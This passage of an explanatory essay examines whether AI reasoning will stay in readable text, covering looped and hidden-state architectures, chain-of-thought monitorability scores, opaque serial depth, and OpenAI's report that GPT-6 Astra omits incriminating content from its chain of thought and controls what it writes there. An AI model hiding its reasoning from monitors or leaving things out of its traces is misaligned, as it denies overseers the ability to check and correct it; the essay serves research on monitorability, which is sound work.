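Looped models are hard to train at the largest scale. Developers split a very large model into stages across many chips, and each batch of text normally passes through every stage once. A loop sends the batch back to an earlier stage, which leaves chips idle. *Hidden Decoding at Scale* (WeChat AI Team, 2026) avoids this by making the input longer. Each token becomes four entries, each with its own embedding, and only the fourth predicts the next token. The KV cache keeps all four, so later tokens can attend to them.

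The WeChat team added Hidden Decoding late in the training of two models with 80 billion and 617 billion parameters and compared them with versions without it. Scores were higher with Hidden Decoding on all nine tests at both sizes, by an average of 2.2 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the larger model scored 91.2%, compared with 89.1% without it. The larger model's lower average gain is hard to interpret because that model had less room to improve on several tests and was trained on only half as much text as its baseline in the final stage.

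The comparison matched the models on training data, but with Hidden Decoding a training batch took 5.1 times as long for the smaller model and 4.4 times as long for the larger. Because the team added Hidden Decoding near the end of training, it raised total training compute by roughly 15% to 20%, and the ordinary models didn't get this extra compute. Hidden Decoding also increased the larger model's stored embeddings from 26.9 billion parameters to 107.4 billion. The 80-billion-parameter model generated text at 83% to 88% of normal speed when handling one request at a time, and at 27% when handling many long requests together.

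A developer who requires readable text could still use recurrent depth, Ouro's loops or Hidden Decoding, because each writes ordinary tokens and sends no top-layer state to the start of the next step. Their gains therefore don't measure performance lost by requiring readable text. The higher scores come mainly from extra computation, which a developer could also get by using a larger model.

Hidden Decoding comes closest to blurring the distinction, because it also stores more hidden states for later tokens. In a small test on a 21-billion-parameter model, making the parallel entries share one cache lowered average accuracy by about 0.8 points, so some of the benefit comes from the additional stored states.

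### Will developers adopt hidden channels?

The main technical reason to expect developers to stay with text is that they would otherwise lose parallel training. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 essay from the research group Aether, discusses "neuralese", or long chains of reasoning that never pass through readable text. It describes a trade-off between training many positions at once and letting each position use everything the model has already computed. Transformers overtook earlier recurrent networks because they could be trained in parallel. Approximations such as training on short chains existed, but according to the essay none had worked at scale.

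Extra passes also add time that more hardware can't easily reduce, because each pass has to wait for the one before. According to the essay, a training run rarely lasts more than six months, so slower batches mean fewer batches per run. Larger batches can make up for this only to a point.

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the model has to evaluate solutions it generated earlier, and the approximate passes don't reproduce the hidden states it had while writing them. When Cai and colleagues relied on approximate passes, accuracy on their practice problems fell from 76% to 13% within 50 steps. Storing and replaying the original states solved the problem, but the replay is exact only if the model hasn't changed since it wrote the solution. Large training systems often save time by using solutions from a slightly older version of the model.

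The case for adoption has become stronger since the essay appeared. Models already generate text one token at a time, so feedback sacrifices no parallelism during generation, including when a model writes its solutions in reinforcement learning. The essay points out that developers are spending a growing share of their compute on such training after pretraining. The full-bandwidth transformer needs extra passes only late in pretraining, and Cai and colleagues needed none before they altered an existing model.

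Two other methods try to avoid the sequential computation. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) interleaves parallel updates so that the model learns to use earlier states without being run token by token. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, prepare the states in advance from the predictions of an existing language model. The new model learns to predict both the next token and the next state, and training stays fully parallel.

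A shortage of good text would also favour feedback. Huang and colleagues found that feedback began to save compute at about 33 unique tokens per parameter when the budget allowed two passes through the data. Among the published models they surveyed with 1 to 10 billion parameters, the median had trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter, including repeats. A developer who still has compute but no new text may gain more from using feedback than from repeating the data again.

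These experiments suggest that losing parallelism makes training moderately more compute-intensive but not impractical. It multiplied pretraining compute by about 1.2 to 1.5 and fine-tuning compute by up to 2.9. But the largest feedback model tested has 4.2 billion parameters, and none of these studies tested whether the method works with the production-line training that large models need.

Readable traces also have commercial value. Developers use them to find out why a model ignored an instruction, to detect misuse and to train other models. This is a strong reason not to replace text with hidden states, but a weaker reason not to add hidden states alongside it, because customers would still see a trace and might not notice that it had become less complete. The Aether essay suggests that companies would be unlikely to keep paying for readable reasoning for long if hidden reasoning were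 much more capable.

The essay cites a prediction market that gave a 47% chance that early transformative AI systems would reason primarily in text. Its author thought this slightly more likely. The essay counts a model as using neuralese if it can carry out more than 10,000 major operations in a row without passing the result through text. An ordinary large model performs about 500 operations per token. The essay counts five operations per layer, so the hidden channel of the 24-layer full-bandwidth transformer would exceed 10,000 operations after about 84 tokens. Ouro applies layers at most 192 times per token, so it would stay below 1,000 operations.

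Developers have so far released looped models more readily than models with feedback between tokens. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, describes Nanbeige 4.2 as the first notable looped model with downloadable weights. Its developers found that two passes gave the best trade-off, because more passes added little and made training much slower. Xiong and colleagues mention another looped model, Inkling 2 Mini from Thinking Machines Lab, which runs its middle layers three times per token. Raschka considers the looping in OpenAI's Astra a "tiny architectural tweak" that shouldn't be credited with the model's abilities.

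Users can't tell from a fluent trace whether a model also passes hidden states forward. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* supports a proposal that AI companies disclose how much hidden reasoning and communication their architectures allow. It also offers a way to measure how many steps in a row a model can take without producing text.

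## How much the largest models still need written reasoning

No public test on a frontier model compares a readable channel with a free one. Researchers have instead measured how well such models do when they write no reasoning at all. Those results are easy to mistake for estimates of the legibility tax, but they concern a different quantity:

value of writing = score with written reasoning − score with no written reasoning

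legibility tax = score with a free channel − score with written reasoning

In much smaller models, the gain from written reasoning can differ greatly from the tax. On GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 38.3% when it answered at once, 71.5% with written steps and 70.0% with LOTUS's hidden steps. Written steps therefore added 33.2 points over answering at once. The tax, which is the hidden-step score minus the written-step score, was −1.5 points, leaving aside differences in compute.

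The value of writing can also fall without showing how large the tax is. In a made-up example, a later model scores 85% when it answers at once and 90% when it writes its reasoning, so writing now adds only 5 points. A free channel might bring the score to 88% or to 97%, so the tax could be −2 points or 7.

### Hard problems solved without written working

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes what these tests have shown about how easy the models are to oversee. In one test, a model must solve mathematics problems without any written working. Each problem's difficulty is measured by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it.

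GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The earlier models in the test had reached about 6 minutes at most, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

The time a person needs to solve a problem is a rough measure of how much reasoning a model needs. A student's 40 minutes include slow arithmetic, false starts and cases checked one after another. A model can check several cases in parallel, or may recall a similar problem, so it may need far fewer sequential steps. Still, without written reasoning, Astra can answer problems that earlier models could not.

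The 40-minute figure measures only Astra's performance without written reasoning. Measuring how much writing helps would also require Astra's results on the same kind of problem with reasoning turned on. Measuring how much performance is lost by using natural language would require a version of Astra that isn't restricted to it.

Researchers also have no standard way to get a model's best performance without written reasoning. Redwood Research points out that a model told to answer immediately may not use its full ability, which would make the measurement too low. Fine-tuning the model on similar problems might fix that, but it might also teach the model something new and make the measurement too high.

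This growing ability does affect one kind of legibility tax. If a model can solve a problem silently, a developer who requires visible reasoning has to pay for tokens the model didn't need. Writing 3,000 tokens where 10 would have been enough takes roughly 300 times as much compute to generate the response. The extra compute comes from requiring coverage, meaning that the model writes out all of its reasoning, since putting the same 10 tokens in clear English would add almost none. A developer could limit the extra compute by asking for full reasoning only where oversight matters most.

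### Better pretraining and unwritten reasoning

OpenAI has studied what makes models better at reasoning without writing. Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that this ability improves as a base model's perplexity falls, and that some changes to the architecture improve it too. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

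perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also collects evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without written reasoning. One plausible reason is that people leave out most of their thinking when they write. To predict the next line of a terse proof, a model has to work out some of the missing steps internally, so pretraining rewards silent reasoning.

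OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's perplexity figures in November 2026 (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). They improve greatly from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and further in a model that OpenAI has not released.

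Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. If so, the company's models gained a great deal from learning to use written reasoning, even though the base models had hardly improved at prediction. This is good evidence that writing was valuable, but it doesn't show whether the same training would have achieved more if the models hadn't been restricted to reasoning in natural language.

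The perplexity trend is somewhat uncertain. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the scores, and it acknowledges measuring them on a small amount of held-out text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

Even if the trend is real, it could raise or lower the performance cost of using natural language. A stronger model may compute more at each token, so it may lose more when it passes on only the token it picked. But it may also finish more of the work in one pass and have less need to pass anything on. In experiments with hidden reasoning steps, most methods fell further behind written reasoning as models grew. These experiments don't settle the question, because the models had at most a few billion parameters.

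### The monitorability tax

A developer can respond to unwritten reasoning by using a model that does less of it. This is the idea behind OpenAI's "monitorability tax", which comes from Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They score how easily a second model can judge the first one's behaviour from its reasoning:

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

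The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the behaviour, and the true negative rate is how often it clears cases that don't. A monitor with rates of 80% and 90% scores 0.72. One that flags every case has rates of 100% and 0%, so it scores zero.

Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test. In the first, the experimenter changes something in the prompt, and the monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the change was made. In the second, the monitor has to identify which steps the model used to reach a correct answer. In the third, the monitor has to predict some property of the final response. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor.

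That helps to explain why a smaller model reasoning at length can be easier to monitor than a larger one that performs about as well. The smaller model probably also does less of its work between tokens, so more of it has to appear in the text. The drawback is any extra compute it needs.

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 2,000 tokens and one with 20 billion needs 12,000 (these figures are also invented). Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the larger model uses about 2 × 100 billion × 2,000 = 400 trillion operations and the smaller one about 480 trillion, a tax of 20%. If the smaller model needed 20,000 tokens, it would use twice as much compute as the larger one. If it needed fewer than 10,000, it would use less compute than the larger one, and the tax would be negative.

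Such a figure is useful to developers who have already decided to keep written reasoning and want to know how much performance they would lose by making the trace more complete, but it isn't an estimate of the legibility tax.

### Opaque serial depth

Some reasoning has to be written down because a model can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces a token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything a person can interpret, such as a written token.

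They count steps as if the model were a circuit of simple operations that take at most two inputs each. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because the circuit first adds four pairs, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. An artificial neuron with four inputs has a depth of four steps: one to multiply each input by its weight, two to add the results and one to apply the neuron's output function.

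If widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, low-depth circuits can't solve some problems that longer computations can, including a standard form of planning under uncertainty. A transformer has to write down intermediate results to solve them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand the upper limits on depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. The limit is 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so a 27-fold increase in parameters raised the limit only 2.6-fold. The true depth could be lower, because a shallower circuit might compute the same thing.

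Redwood Research's version, called NLS depth, tightens the rule for what counts as readable. A step counts as readable only if:

- the model produces ordinary tokens whose meanings come from pretraining
- training has not turned those tokens into a code for another kind of data
- training does not send gradients back through the tokens, as it does through hidden states

Coconut's hidden states and Ramji and colleagues' invented tokens fail this test. The full-bandwidth transformer fails it too, even though it writes ordinary text, because its hidden states provide a path around the tokens. For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximate formula

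depth = layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ length + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. Width is the number of coordinates in a hidden state, and length is the number of tokens in the context. For a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, log₂ 8,192 is 13 and log₂ 131,072 is 17, so

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160.

The table applies the same formula to changes in that model. Each latent step or invented token adds another full pass.

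| Design | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning of any length within the context | 5,160 |
| The same, with the width doubled | 5,400 |
| All 60 layers run four times per token | 20,640 |
| 128 invented tokens before the answer | 660,000 |
| Three agents that each take 80 latent steps and pass on their caches | 1.2 million |
| 1,000 latent steps | 5.2 million |

Writing more text doesn't lengthen the longest chain of hidden computation, because the chain starts again at every token. The same is true when agents send each other text. If they exchange hidden states instead, the chain can run through all of them.

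Redwood Research reports that no open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The 1,000 latent steps in the example would have a depth of about 300 times 17,000. Redwood Research also found that depth in open models has grown slowly in recent years and mostly follows the number of layers.

The two versions give different numbers for the same model, so their results can't be mixed. For Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, Redwood Research's formula gives about 5,300, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure. Redwood Research allows each operation to be any function of two numbers, so each step can do more work.

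NLS depth has the advantage that a developer can calculate it before training a model, but this means it can't reflect what training does to the text. It counts a trace full of phrases like o3's "disclaim disclaim" as readable. The formula can also mislead by giving too high a figure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth for its number of layers, which Redwood Research considers a flaw in the definition because the long chains involved do very little computation.

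Depth limits what a model could do, much as the number of bits in a hidden state limits what it could convey. Small models trained to reason in hidden states often failed to track more than a few intermediate values, although their designs allowed longer chains. A depth of 5.2 million would therefore be a reason to test for hidden reasoning, but not evidence of a positive legibility tax.

A low depth may not be very reassuring either. The computer scientist Geoffrey Irving has asked specialists in circuit complexity about this kind of argument, and they agree, as quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, that a limit on depth has to be very low to rule out much. Irving argues that a limit in the hundreds, apparently counted in layers, is no real limit. Existing models already have around a hundred layers, and Astra's results in mathematics suggest that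 it can do a good deal of reasoning within whatever depth it has.

### Why GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Monitoring seems to have become harder because the traces leave out more of what a monitor needs.

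Shortly before the release, the news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, running some of its layers more than once per token. A looped model that reasons in text still writes a token after each set of passes, and Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't suppress a chain of thought. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, is therefore wrong about such models when he describes looped models as producing no readable text except the final answer. A model that computes more per token might need to write fewer tokens, but so might a larger model without loops.

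Jakub Pachocki responded that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He still expected monitoring to become harder, for reasons that don't depend on architecture changes. His statement limits how much of the change could be due to loops, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so Astra's depth can't be calculated from it.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asks whether OpenAI could easily raise the number after training. The published evidence is mixed. One model with 3.5 billion parameters was trained with an average of 32 loops and could use 64 afterwards, while other designs became unpredictable beyond the number they were trained with. Loopie, a newer looped model with 20 billion parameters, uses only two.

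Better pretraining is the best-supported explanation for Astra's stronger unwritten reasoning, since perplexity fell sharply over the same period and predicts this ability in other models. But Jeffrey Wang and colleagues also found that some architectural changes help, and draganover argues that these changes can add to the effect of lower perplexity. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear and the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

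A rough calculation suggests that greater depth could explain the rise from 6 minutes to 40 in AISI's test. In a study of open models, having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubling of the length of tasks a model could do without written reasoning, measured by how long they take humans. On that trend, twice as many layers would multiply the time by about 6, close to the rise AISI found. The agreement may be a coincidence. The study had several confounders, its authors are not very confident in the 1.3 figure, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Pachocki also compared Astra with GPT-4, not with the models that reached 6 minutes.

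*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that more passes per token don't make a looped model write less. It tested Ouro's models on eight tasks with different numbers of passes, and the length of the written reasoning stayed fairly stable on most of them. However, Ouro's developers built it to use four passes, and the comparison went up to eight. A model trained from the start with more passes might learn to write less.

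Another possible cause is the model's control over the text it writes. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. A model with more control could leave something out of its written reasoning without being any better at solving problems without writing. OpenAI has not published how much each cause contributed in Astra.

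Even if loops turn out to be responsible, that won't show how large the legibility tax is, because as far as public reports show, Astra passes information from one token to the next just as an ordinary transformer does.
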